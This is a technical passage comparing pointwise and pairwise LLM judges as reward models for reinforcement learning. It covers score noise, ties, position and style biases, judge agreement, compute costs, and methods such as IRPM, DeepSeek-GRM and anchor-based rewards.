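Drift can also make a judge look better than it is. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but at only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average. About 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores was between prompts, which doesn't help in choosing among responses to the same prompt. Picking the top-scoring response captured 21% of the improvement that perfect picks would have made over random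 ones.

GRPO can't remove drift between calls. The meaning of a 7 may shift slightly each time a generative judge reads a response. *The Coin Flip Judge?* had two OpenAI models score the same responses 50 times each on a 10-point scale, and 44.7% of the variance in the scores was noise between repeats. The standard deviation of that noise was about 0.6 points, so a single score was uncertain by about 1.2 points either way.

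A pairwise judge can apply the same standard to both responses, while separate pointwise calls may apply different standards. This is an advantage, but averaging several pointwise scores also reduces the noise from differing standards (averaging four would halve it), and a scalar reward model doesn't have this noise.

### Scores that bunch together

Judges often use only a small part of the scale when they give pointwise ratings. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) used nearly identical prompts for pairwise and pointwise judgments, and found that pointwise ratings on a 0-to-10 scale clustered between 5 and 7 unless the prompt discouraged it.

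Bunched scores are harmful when the differences between them are smaller than the noise or disappear in rounding. Otherwise, small differences are fine because GRPO ignores the scale of the scores. If four rollouts all score 8, the policy can't learn which was best.

Landesberg tested how much a direct comparison helps by giving GPT-5 the same 7,000 pairs in both formats:

| Format | Ties | Accuracy when not tied | Accuracy with ties counted as half right | Share of possible improvement captured |
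|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 75.2% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

GPT-5 was more accurate when it compared two responses directly than when it scored them separately, even though it had to decide nearly all the pairs in direct comparison, while the pairs that separate scoring left untied were presumably easier. On 3,662 pairs, the separate scores were tied but the reference scores differed. When GPT-5 saw both responses, it picked a winner in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time.

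These results show that GPT-5 could tell many of the tied responses apart, but they don't show that it needed to see them together. Its scores used only about 20 of the values between 0 and 100. A developer can get a finer score by averaging several calls or by weighting each possible score by the probability the model gives it. Landesberg's comparison includes neither method. Scoring separately also does much less harm to some judges' results. On 500 of the prompts, using GPT-5.2's separate scores to choose among four responses captured 69.4% of the possible improvement.

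Landesberg also reports a stricter test with four candidates, in which the judge compared every pair and the analysis counted the tokens each method used. Pairwise judging did worse than pointwise scoring in this test with GPT-4.1-mini and, in a small pilot, with GPT-5.

*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) also suggests that the problem comes partly from the output format. It converted pointwise scores into verdicts on the same pairs that the models had compared directly, and found no significant difference between the two formats. Many models gave every response the same score, so their scores could not show which response in a pair was better. But when Qwen2.5 72B judged coherence, its scores varied and agreed with the reference labels better than its direct comparisons did (0.353 versus 0.245, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

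### What a comparison cancels

The third premise is easier to assess with a simple model of a judge's errors. Let q be a response's true quality, m an error that would affect both responses equally, such as an overly strict standard, and e an error specific to one response. If the judge makes the same error m on both, its estimate of the difference is

[ q(y) + m + e ] − [ q(y′) + m + e′ ] = q(y) − q(y′) + e − e′

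When a judge scores two responses in separate calls, it may be stricter in one than in the other, which adds noise to the comparison. Suppose the true gap between the responses is 0.3, the error from strictness (m) has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the error specific to each response (e) has a standard deviation of 0.3. If the errors are normally distributed, the judge picks the better response 76% of the time when m is the same for both responses and cancels, and 64% of the time when m varies independently between them.

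Errors can also cancel without joint input. Suppose a scalar reward model wrongly treats a safe medicine as dangerous, and both responses recommend it. If the model lowers both scores by a similar amount, subtracting one score from the other removes most of the error. Joint input should therefore help judges that reason afresh on each call the most, and scalar models less.

Most experiments change the input and the output together, because the pointwise judge returns scores and the pairwise judge names a winner. *MENLO* (2025), a study of how natural chatbot responses sound in 47 languages, kept the output the same. Its judges graded responses from 1 to 5 with a detailed rubric, either one at a time or two side by side. Seeing both responses improved their accuracy at predicting people's preferences by up to 18.0% and a measure of how well the individual grades matched people's grades by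 up to 12.4%.

Adding three graded examples to the pointwise prompt barely improved the preference predictions, which remained 15.1% behind the side-by-side grades on average. The examples should have clarified what each grade meant, so seeing the second response seems to have helped in some other way, perhaps by exposing faults that are hard to notice when a response is read alone.

### Agreement between judges

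If comparing responses is easier than scoring them, different judges should agree more when they compare. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) tested this on benchmarks that use a language model as the judge. The analysis separates real differences between AI systems from judges' disagreements about particular systems. Judges who are equally strict overall can still disagree in this way, for example when one ranks a chatbot higher than the others do.

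More prompts can't average away such disagreements. Let V_s be the variance between systems and V_sj the variance from judges' disagreements about them. Even with unlimited prompts, the reliability of a single judge can't exceed

V_s / (V_s + V_sj)

A value of 1 means that every judge would find the same differences between systems.

In the main study, judges scored 42 systems' responses on a 0–5 rubric. For the pairwise test, four judges compared responses from 12 systems with GPT-4o-mini's on 24 prompts, in both orders, and the final analysis kept 11 of the systems. There, V_s was 0.0801 and V_sj was 0.0011:

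| Judging method | Limit on one judge's reliability |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench prompts, 0–5 rubric, nine judges | 0.600 |
| MT-Bench prompts, 0–5 rubric, six current judges | 0.798 |
| Other prompt sets, 0–5 rubric, six current judges | 0.829–0.929 |
| Binary preference, both orders | 0.986 |
| Binary preference, one order at a time, without the 2023 models | 0.954–0.974 |

When judges stated a preference, disagreement about particular systems was about 1% as large as the real differences between systems. When six current judges used the rubric, it was 8% to 25% as large.

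The two tests used different systems and judges, so the gap isn't due to the format alone. The pairwise test was also small, and the 95% interval for its main result runs from 0.934 to 1, but the lower bound is still above every rubric result in the table.

Some of the disagreement under the rubric may also be harmless in training. If one judge gives three systems scores of 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them 2.5, 3 and 3.5, the analysis counts this as disagreement about the systems. But both judges rank the systems the same way, and GRPO would compute the same advantages from either set of scores. A binary preference avoids this kind of disagreement because it has no scale that judges can stretch or compress.

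In pairwise judging, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first than when it came second. This effect was 1.23 times as large as the median improvement in the 53 published win-rate claims Anand collected, which was 7.0 points. It also varied between systems, reaching 25 points for one. The main pairwise result comes from judging in both orders, which balances out the effect.

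Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. In Anand's data on summaries, a larger panel of judges and more articles raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959, but the correlation with experts' rankings rose only from 0.596 to 0.710. A bias that all the judges share, such as a preference for long responses, makes them agree more.

### Repeated verdicts on similar responses

Anand's reliability figures are for win rates over many prompts, but reinforcement learning uses individual verdicts, often on similar responses. *The Coin Flip Judge?* tested something closer to this. It used 29 pairs of good responses, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, and asked each judge to compare each pair 50 times.

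On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. The rate was above 20% for 28% of the pairs and reached 56% for one pair (it can exceed 50% because the judge could also call a tie). A single verdict matched the majority of 50 verdicts 86.6% of the time, and it took 11 verdicts to reach 95%. The average gap between the two responses' scores was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. According to the study, pairwise verdicts can make a weak or nonexistent difference look decisive.

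That's a good reason not to treat a single verdict as proof of a real difference, but it doesn't show that separate scores are more stable. Based on the study's figures, they would probably be less stable. If each score has noise of 0.6 points, the difference between two scores has noise of about 0.85. With normally distributed noise and average gaps of 0.19 and 0.36, the response with the lower average would score higher in 34% to 41% of single comparisons. This estimate is rough because the real scores were on a coarse scale and would often tie, but it is far above 13.6%.

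A stable verdict could still reflect something other than quality. The study randomized the order of the responses, but it used the label A both for the response shown first and for the one GPT-4o-mini wrote. A steady preference for A could therefore come from its position, its author or its text. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning also changed the most common verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

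### When the rival response changes the judgment

A pairwise judge's assessment of a response can depend on the other response in the pair. This helps if the other response reveals a subtle mistake, but hurts if it draws attention to something irrelevant. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested the harmful case in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, using four open models as judges, two with 3 billion parameters and two with 70 billion or more.

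Tripathi and colleagues began with 400 prompts that each contained a question and three formatting rules. GPT-4 wrote responses that followed all three rules, then rewrote them in a more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering style without breaking the rules. The judges were told to consider only the formatting, so the right verdict between an original and its rewrite was a tie. When the judges scored each response separately, the scores tied on 84.6% to 93.2% of the pairs. When they compared the responses directly, they called a tie on only 2.4% to 7.3%, even though the prompt offered that option and they saw each pair in both orders.

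A second experiment used ordinary responses from the MT-Bench benchmark. The judge first chose between two responses, and OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the losing response in one of the three styles. Its instructions were to leave the facts and figures alone, including any mistakes. The judge then chose again:

| Style added to the losing response | Preference flipped, separate scores | Preference flipped, direct comparison |
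|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 9.0% | 35.5% |
| Elaborate | 9.3% | 35.2% |
| Flattering | 9.7% | 34.9% |

The larger judges weren't consistently more resistant. Under direct comparison, the 70-billion-parameter Llama's preferences flipped 37.8% of the time, compared with 32.8% for the 3-billion-parameter one.

Comparison can magnify a bias for the same reason that it reveals small differences in quality. Suppose a judge thinks two responses deserve an 8, but gives one an extra 0.2 for its confident tone. If it scores them separately in whole numbers, both get an 8 and the bias has no effect. In a direct comparison, the responses tie on quality, so the tone decides the verdict. Asking more judges doesn't help if they all like a confident tone.

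Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found signs that comparison also changes how much weight a judge gives a flaw. In 64 of the 100 wrong pairwise verdicts they examined, the judge's explanation correctly described the weaknesses of the response the judge chose. One judge praised the pun in a headline about spinach and chose that headline over the one people preferred.

A low flip rate is only a good sign if the judge can still tell better responses from worse ones, since a judge that gave every response a 7 would never flip. In another test, Tripathi and colleagues found that pointwise judges could still detect faults when the tone changed. They gave the two larger judges one response that followed all three formatting rules and another that broke one, two or all three. When they made the faulty response more assertive, the accuracy of separate scores stayed about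 the same, while pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially when the response broke only one or two rules.

The 35% flip rate on MT-Bench is harder to interpret. Some of the original responses came from weak models such as Alpaca-13B, and o3-mini may have made them clearer as well as more assertive, so some flips may have been correct. Tripathi and colleagues also didn't test a neutral rewrite, which would have shown how many preferences flip after any change of wording. The judges date from 2024 and don't include GPT models, partly because the researchers had used them to write or modify the responses.

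Jeong and colleagues did test GPT models, on ordinary MT-Bench pairs and on LLMBar-Adversarial, a set of 319 pairs in which the worse response looks good but doesn't follow the instruction. The table shows how often the judges agreed with people:

| Judge | MT-Bench, separate scores | MT-Bench, direct comparison | LLMBar, separate scores | LLMBar, direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
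| GPT-4o-mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

Direct comparison did better on ordinary pairs and worse on misleading ones, but the disadvantage shrank from 16 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2 with GPT-4o. More capable judges may be less affected by misleading pairs.

The contrast between the two benchmarks may also come partly from how Jeong and colleagues computed the scores. On MT-Bench, they used the judge's rating as written, so two responses could easily tie. On LLMBar, they weighted the possible ratings by their probabilities, which gives finer scores. Part of the pairwise advantage on MT-Bench could therefore come from coarse pointwise scores.

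PRePair is a compromise in which the judge analyzes each response separately and then reads both analyses before choosing. It raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on LLMBar from 68.0% to 78.1%, about the same as when the model scored each response separately. When the model wrote the same kind of analysis with both responses in view, its accuracy was only 68.7%, which suggests that analyzing them separately mattered. On MT-Bench, however, PRePair lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 67.2% to 64.1%.

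*Backbone-Adaptive Evidence Routing for Robust Pairwise LLM Judging* (2026) later tested PRePair with two 8B judges on four benchmarks. PRePair did worse than direct comparison in both orders in seven of the eight cases. On RewardBench, Qwen3-8B scored 81.9% with direct comparison and 69.3% with PRePair. Unlike LLMBar, these benchmarks aren't designed to mislead judges, so the result doesn't refute the original one, but it makes PRePair a poor default.

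The distraction effect also has some support in recorded speech. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) found that judges consistently preferred louder clips and richer content when comparing pairs, but these preferences were often weak when they scored clips separately. When the researchers added a second of silence to each end of a clip, one judge's score for it barely changed, but its preference for the padded clip over the original fell to 0.069. Other judges showed mixed effects or many ties.

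A third response can also affect the verdict on the other two. Tripathi and colleagues asked Llama 3 judges to rank three responses, then replaced one of them. When the replaced response was listed last, the order of the other two reversed in 7.1% of cases with the 70B judge and 10.5% with the 8B judge. When it was listed first, the rates were 13.5% and 17.0%. That difference makes sense for models in which each token can draw only on earlier ones. The test doesn't show, though, how many rankings would have changed if the judges had been rerun on the same three responses.

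### Matched comparisons

The clearest evidence comes from experiments that use the same underlying model and the same data for both formats. For the T5-XXL models of Zhao and colleagues and for J1, this includes the training data. The GPT judges had no training for the task, so only the prompt changed:

| Judge and test | Separate scores | Direct comparison | Form of the separate score |
|---|---|---|---|
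| T5-XXL, summaries | 71.3% | 73.2% | Probability of "Good" |
| J1 8B, PPE Correctness | 58.5% | 58.3% | Number from 0 to 10, trained on pairs |
| J1 70B, PPE Correctness | 71.9% | 72.2% | Number from 0 to 10, trained on pairs |
| GPT-4o, LLMBar-Adversarial | 87.8% | 85.9% | Ratings weighted by probability |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 52.3% | 69.4% | Rating as written |
| GPT-5, Chatbot Arena prompts | 60.5% | 80.6% | About 20 distinct values |

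(The J1 and GPT-5 figures count a tie as half right, and the J1 figures do the same for a verdict that flips when the responses swap places.)

The two formats come within about two points of each other when the pointwise judge has been trained to score or gives fine-grained scores. Direct comparison does better by 17 to 20 points when an untrained judge writes a coarse score. This pattern is only suggestive, because the tests also differ in other ways. *MENLO* is an exception, since its judges gave grades from 1 to 5 in both formats and still did better when they saw both responses. But a developer who sees a large pairwise advantage should first check how many of the pointwise scores are tied.

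Meta's pairwise reward model beat its pointwise one by only 1.5 to 2 points, which fits the same pattern. That gain is useful, but other design choices can produce larger ones.

Model size affects accuracy much more than the format does. Moving from 8B to 70B raised J1's accuracy by more than 13 points in both formats, so a comparison between a large pairwise judge and a small pointwise one is weak evidence about which format is better.

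Written reasoning can matter just as much, but it doesn't always help. *Backbone-Adaptive Evidence Routing for Robust Pairwise LLM Judging* tested 8B judges on JudgeBench. Reasoning before the verdict raised Qwen3-8B's pairwise accuracy from 58.5% to 66.7%, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's from 49.6% to 37.4%.

A Bradley–Terry model built on Gemma 2 27B scored 66.7% on PPE Correctness, according to Liu and colleagues. DeepSeek-GRM, also built on Gemma 2 27B, scored 59.8% in the figures that Whitehouse and colleagues reprint. DeepSeek-GRM can take both responses as input, but it also differs from the Bradley–Terry model in its output and training, so we can't tell from the seven-point gap whether seeing both responses helped or hurt.

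High pairwise accuracy can also overstate how well a judge understands the responses, because a judge that guesses is right half the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared judges' written critiques with people's critiques of the same pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet often picked the right response without identifying the main reason people gave, with mismatch rates of 26.1% and 33.6% respectively. These rates may be too high, because another language model did the matching and a critique can be sound without resembling a person's. Accurate ranking also doesn't guarantee a good reward. *RRC* found that a ranking advantage shrinks once token probabilities serve as the reward.

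Training on pairs can also help a judge that will score single responses. Responses to different requests differ in many ways at once, so separate labels don't show which difference mattered, but a pair can isolate it. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on both single responses and pairs, then used it only on single responses, with one call for each. The trained judge beat Gemini 3.6 Flash, the strongest untrained judge in the study, by 11.8 points. Much of that lead may come from training for the task rather than from the pairs.

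## The cost of comparisons during training

In reinforcement learning, the reward model judges every rollout at every step. A pointwise reward model needs n judge calls for a group of n rollouts. Comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2 calls, because each rollout is paired with n − 1 others and each comparison covers two rollouts. Judging every pair in both orders, to cancel position bias, doubles this to n(n − 1).

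| Rollouts to judge | Pointwise | All pairs, one order | All pairs, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group of 8 | 8 | 28 | 56 |
| One group of 16 | 16 | 120 | 240 |
| Training step, 128 groups of 8 | 1,024 | 3,584 | 7,168 |
| Training step, 128 groups of 16 | 2,048 | 15,360 | 30,720 |

Doubling the number of rollouts in a group doubles the calls to a pointwise reward model, but roughly quadruples the calls to a pairwise one if every pair is compared. *Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on reward models for image generation, uses pointwise rewards because they leave room for larger groups. A developer can also make fewer pairwise calls by comparing each rollout with only a few others, or with one reference response, but then its reward depends partly on which responses it is compared with.

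The number of calls grows this fast only because GRPO needs a reward for every rollout in a group. *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) samples two responses per prompt, compares them in both orders and trains on the resulting preference with DPO. This takes two calls, the same number that a pointwise model would need to score both responses.

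### Why the count understates the difference

Each pairwise call also processes more text. If the prompt has 500 tokens and each response has 1,000, a pointwise call processes 1,500 tokens and a pairwise call processes 2,500. For a group of eight responses, the pointwise model processes 12,000 tokens, while a pairwise model that compares every pair in both orders processes 140,000. The pairwise model makes 7 times as many calls but processes almost 12 times as many tokens. With a very short prompt, the token ratio approaches 2(n − 1) for n responses, which is 14 for eight responses and 30 for sixteen. Software that reuses the computation for text shared by the start of several calls can avoid about half of the pairwise processing, but it still has to process the second response in every call.

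Generative judges also have to write, which is slower than reading because the model produces its tokens one after another. If a judge writes 500 tokens of reasoning per call, scoring the group of eight pointwise takes 4,000 tokens, while judging every pair in both orders takes 28,000. Writing slows even pointwise generative models. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek-GRM is much slower than a scalar model of the same size, which limits its use in large-scale reinforcement learning.

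Pairwise judging also leaves more work until the end of a step. Suppose seven of a group's eight rollouts finish early and the eighth takes much longer. A pointwise model can score the first seven while the policy is still generating the eighth, which leaves one call. A pairwise judge can compare the first seven, which covers 21 of the 28 pairs, but the other seven pairs all include the eighth rollout and have to wait for it. GRPO can't compute any advantages until the whole group has rewards, so both designs have to wait for the slowest rollout.

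The comparisons don't depend on one another, so a developer with enough hardware can run them in parallel, which reduces the delay but not the computation.

### When only the winner matters

Best-of-n sampling needs far fewer comparisons because it only has to find one winner. In a knockout, each comparison eliminates one response, so n − 1 comparisons leave one. Sixteen responses need 15 comparisons, instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Lee and colleagues use a knockout to pick the best of a model's own responses. They average the judge's probabilities over both orders, so 15 comparisons take 30 calls.

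The 15 comparisons can't all run at once, since each round needs the winners of the previous one. The final winner may not be the best response, since one wrong verdict can eliminate the best one in the first round. If the preferences form a cycle, the winner can also depend on how the responses are paired.

A plain knockout gives GRPO much less information. Eight of the sixteen responses drop out after a single comparison, which leaves little basis for ranking those eight against one another. Some of them may be better than responses that reached the second round by beating weaker opponents.

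### Learning from pairs, scoring one at a time

A developer can instead use comparisons only to train the reward model, and then score rollouts one at a time. Ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models work this way. This is harder with a generative judge, because the label records which response won but not what score the judge should give it in a written critique.

*IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) solves this by comparing groups of judgments. The model reads a prompt and one response, writes a critique and then gives a score from 0 to 10. For each labeled pair, it judges each response four times, in separate calls. Each judgment of the preferred response gets a reward of 1 if its score is above the rejected response's average, and −1 otherwise. The rule is reversed for the rejected response, whose judgments get 1 only if they score below the preferred response's average.

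Suppose the scores come out like this:

| Response | Four scores | Average | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 8, 7, 6, 5 | 6.5 | 1, 1, 1, −1 |
| Rejected | 7, 5, 4, 4 | 5 | −1, 1, 1, 1 |

GRPO then computes advantages separately for each response's four judgments. In both groups, the three successful judgments get an advantage of 0.58 and the failed one gets −1.73. The model becomes less likely to write critiques like the one that gave the preferred response only a 5. If all four judgments of a response succeed, their advantages are zero, so those judgments no longer train the model to widen the gap between the scores.

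When annotators marked the preferred response as "much better", its score has to exceed the other response's average by more than one point, so the 6 in the example would fail. With an 8-billion-parameter model, this margin raised average accuracy on two benchmarks from 72.9% to 74.0%. Leaving out pairs with weak preferences helped more, as training on the full dataset gave only 70.7%.

The method began as an extension of Bradley–Terry. A generative judge's score varies from call to call, so Song and colleagues average the Bradley–Terry probability over the possible scores. They estimate it from G judgments of each response:

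P(y_c ≻ y_r | x) ≈ (1/G²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ σ( sᵢᶜ − sⱼʳ )

Here y_c is the preferred response, y_r is the rejected one, and sᵢᶜ and sⱼʳ are their scores. With four judgments of each, the formula uses 16 score differences. These are only subtractions, so they need no judge calls beyond the original eight.

Using this formula directly for the rewards made training collapse. The logistic function keeps rising as the gap widens, so the model could get a higher reward by giving more extreme scores even after it had the order right. Song and colleagues suggest that GRPO's normalization amplified the differences. They also argue that, with enough judgments, the formula leads to the same optimum as the underlying Bradley–Terry objective. But that argument concerns the version that collapsed, so it doesn't explain why the simpler rule based on averages works, and the evidence for that rule is experimental.

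### How accurate IRPM is, and what it saves

Song and colleagues trained three kinds of reward model from Qwen3-32B on the same 21,000 or so human preferences:

| Model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 74.3% | 68.9% | 71.6% |
| IRPM | 79.6% | 74.6% | 77.1% |
| Pairwise generative | 84.3% | 71.1% | 77.7% |

IRPM nearly matches the pairwise model on average, but their results differ by benchmark. The pairwise model is 4.7 points better on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can detect subtle changes in content and ignore style. Reading both responses together should help most on this kind of test. IRPM is 3.5 points better on JudgeBench. In a separate test with 8-billion-parameter models, the pairwise judge was 0.9 to 1.9 points better on average when both designs could sample the same number of judgments during training.

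To measure the saving, Song and colleagues timed IRPM against a Bradley–Terry model and RM-R1, a pairwise judge that reasons before its verdict. All three used Qwen3-32B, the same data and the same hardware:

| Reward model | Training the reward model | Training the policy | Total | Reward time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 21 hours | 38 hours | 59 hours | 133 seconds |
| IRPM | 82 hours | 47 hours | 129 hours | 210 seconds |
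| RM-R1, pairwise | 60 hours | 108 hours | 168 hours | 560 seconds |

IRPM took 22 hours longer to train than RM-R1 but saved 61 hours when training the policy, for a net saving of 39 hours, or 23%. A developer who reuses the reward model for a second policy would save the full 61 hours on that run. By a rough breakdown of the times in the table, IRPM's critiques add 77 seconds per step to the Bradley–Terry model's time, and pairwise judging adds another 350, though some of the 350 may come from RM-R1 writing longer reasoning.

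The paper also estimates the saving by comparing IRPM with RRM, the pairwise judge from *Reward Reasoning Model*. For a group of eight rollouts, IRPM needs 8 calls and RRM needs 32, because RRM compares each rollout with four sampled opponents. But comparing every pair once would take only 28 calls, so sampling four opponents saves calls only in larger groups. With 16 rollouts, for example, it takes 64 calls instead of 120.

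A reward model that takes less computation is only useful if the policy still learns from it. Song and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with each reward model and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. Training with IRPM raised its accuracy from 47.9% to 54.0%, a better result than with RRM, and took a quarter as many reward model calls. The reported win over RM-R1 comes from a version that averages four IRPM scores per response, which reached 56.6% but used about as much computation as the pairwise judges. Since MMLU-Pro's questions have known answers, neither result shows how well IRPM would work for open-ended writing, where developers most need a reward model.

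### What separate scoring loses

Scoring responses separately makes ties more likely. The 32-billion-parameter IRPM gave both responses the same score on 8.2% of benchmark pairs, and the rate may be higher in training, where the responses are more alike.

Averaging several scores removes most of the ties, but it also uses up the saving:

| IRPM scores averaged per response | Ties | Average accuracy on four benchmarks | Calls for 8 rollouts |
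|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2% | 77.2% | 8 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 79.6% | 16 |
| 8 | 0.47% | 81.4% | 64 |

With eight scores per response, IRPM comes close to the 81.8% of the best pairwise judge in the comparison, a 32-billion-parameter version of J1. But this takes 64 calls for a group of eight responses, more than the 56 needed to compare every pair in both orders. Each IRPM call still processes only one response, and the number of calls grows in proportion to the group size, so 16 rollouts would take 128 calls, compared with 240 for pairwise comparison. Averaging two scores seems like a better tradeoff, since it gives more than half of the gain with 16 calls for a group of eight.

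Song and colleagues also want developers to be able to compare scores across different sets of responses. Their training doesn't guarantee this across prompts because, like Bradley–Terry training, it largely leaves open what constant could be added to all of a prompt's scores. Only the written rubric, which describes what a score of 4 or 8 means, links the scales for different prompts.

Scalar models seem to lose less from scoring responses separately. Liu and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry model and a scalar pairwise model from Gemma 2 27B on the same data. Across four benchmarks, the Bradley–Terry model averaged 68.6% and the pairwise model averaged 69.0%. The pairwise model scored 5.4 points higher on RewardBench but lower on both parts of PPE. For a developer using scalar models, an average gain of 0.4 points is a weak reason to spend compute on every comparison.

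### Scoring the whole group in one call

DeepSeek-GRM also learns to score individual responses from preferences, but it can read all the responses together. During training, it receives a reward of 1 if it scores the best response strictly higher than every other, and −1 otherwise. The labels don't have to include an exact score for the best response, such as 7 or 9.

One call to the judge can cover all the responses to a prompt, so a training step with 128 prompts needs 128 calls, fewer than pointwise scoring needs. Each call is longer, but the judge reads each response only once. On sets of several responses from the benchmark RMB, DeepSeek-GRM did about as well reading the whole set at once as reading pairs. On helpfulness, it found the best response 62.3% of the time with whole sets and 62.1% with pairs. On harmlessness, the figures were 57.0% with whole sets and 57.5% with pairs.

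DeepSeek-GRM can also score a response on its own. Liu and colleagues tested this on ReaLMistake, a benchmark for finding errors in single responses. The measure is the chance that a judge ranks a randomly chosen response without errors above one with errors, so guessing gives 50%. DeepSeek-GRM scored 72.2%, compared with 69.3% for the Bradley–Terry model and 65.8% for the original Gemma 2 27B. Its training data included single answers labeled correct or incorrect, so the result doesn't show that preferences alone taught it to score single responses.

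*RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge to evaluate whole groups of responses. The judge takes a written principle, such as a preference for concise answers, along with all the responses, and returns a ranking and a score for each response. Its training penalizes a reversed pair more when the true scores are far apart. If the true scores are 5, 2 and 1, reversing the first two responses is penalized more than reversing the last two. This suits GRPO, where the size of the gaps between scores affects the advantages.

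With either model, a response's score can change when the other responses in the group change. A judge that reads the whole group also can't start until the slowest rollout is finished.

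## Turning comparisons into rewards with a reference response

A pairwise model can give each rollout a number if it compares every rollout for a prompt with the same reference response, or anchor. The reward is the probability that the rollout wins:

r(y) = P(y ≻ a | x)

Here a is the anchor and x is the prompt. GRPO or PPO can use these numbers like any other reward. The table shows four kinds of anchor that developers have tried, and the judge calls each needs for a group of eight rollouts:

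| Anchor | Reward | Judge calls for 8 rollouts | Does the anchor change during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good response prepared in advance | Win probability, averaged over both orders | 16 | No |
| The policy's most likely response | Probability of the verdict token | 8 | Yes |
| A random rollout from the same group | +1 or −1 | 7 | Yes |
| Eight responses from a fixed model | Number of anchors beaten | 64 | No |

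### How an anchor can hide differences

If preferences follow Bradley–Terry, the reward is the logistic function of the rollout's score minus the anchor's score. The logistic curve is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends, so the anchor's score determines how well the reward separates two responses. Suppose the responses have scores of 3 and 4:

| Anchor's score | Reward for the response at 3 | Reward for the response at 4 | Difference |
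|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.953 | 0.982 | 0.03 |
| 3.5 | 0.378 | 0.622 | 0.24 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.047 | 0.03 |

In a direct comparison, the response at 4 would beat the response at 3 with probability 0.73. But both nearly always beat an anchor at 0 and lose to an anchor at 7, so either anchor gives them almost the same reward, a problem known as saturation.

In PPO, a smaller difference in reward means a smaller difference in advantage, so moving the anchor from 3.5 to 0 weakens the signal by a factor of eight. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so if the group contained only these two responses and the probabilities were exact, their advantages would be 1 and −1 with any of the three anchors.

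Real judges' probabilities aren't exact, and GRPO magnifies their errors along with the differences. Many judges also return only a winner. With one verdict per response, the better response gets the higher reward 39% of the time and the lower reward 14% of the time against the anchor at 3.5. Against the anchor at 0, those figures fall to 5% and 2%. The rest of the time, the two rewards are equal.

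Saturation also changes the spacing of the advantages in a larger group. For four rollouts with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, GRPO gives:

| Reward | Advantages |
|---|---|
| The scores themselves | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Win probability against an anchor at 2.5 | −1.32, −0.51, 0.51, 1.32 |
| Win probability against an anchor at 0 | −1.60, −0.06, 0.68, 0.98 |

With the weak anchor, training mainly pushes the policy away from the worst response and makes little distinction between the best two.

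A developer could avoid saturation by using the log-odds of winning as the reward. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds equal the rollout's score minus the anchor's, and the anchor's score cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so the choice of anchor makes no difference. If preferences are cyclic, the anchor can still change which response training favors. Using log-odds also requires accurate probabilities close to 0 and 1, which judges that reason in writing rarely provide.

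Leaderboards that compare every model with one anchor appear to have the same problem. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) tested 22 anchors on the Arena-Hard v2.0 benchmark and found that the best and worst models made poor anchors. Nearly every model loses to the best model and beats the worst, so the results are of little help in ranking the others. The choice of anchor affected the results about as much as the choice of judge.

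Developers can check for saturation before training by scoring some groups of rollouts and measuring how much the rewards vary within each group. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) models the average reward under GRPO as rising in proportion to this variation. Predictions based on measurements from the start of training had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. This relationship isn't specific to anchors, but it suggests that a reward with almost no variation at the start will rise slowly.

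### A good response prepared in advance

Xu and colleagues at ByteDance use one fixed anchor per prompt in their method, Pairwise-RL. They call it the "ground truth", although nobody has checked that it is correct. To choose it, they sample several responses from the model that reinforcement learning will start from and keep the one that a pointwise reward model scores highest. This pairwise method therefore still relies on a pointwise model.

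The judge compares each rollout with the anchor in both orders, and the reward is the average of the rollout's two win probabilities. If a rollout is identical to the anchor, its reward is exactly 0.5, even when the judge has a position bias.

PPO's value network has to predict a reward that depends on an anchor the policy isn't given. Xu and colleagues found that adding the anchor to the value network's input improved the trained policy in five of six categories, raising reasoning from 36.8 to 39.5. They trained the version without the anchor on scores from a pointwise approximation of the pairwise model, so errors in those scores may partly explain its poor result. GRPO avoids the issue because it compares each reward with those of other rollouts scored against the same anchor.

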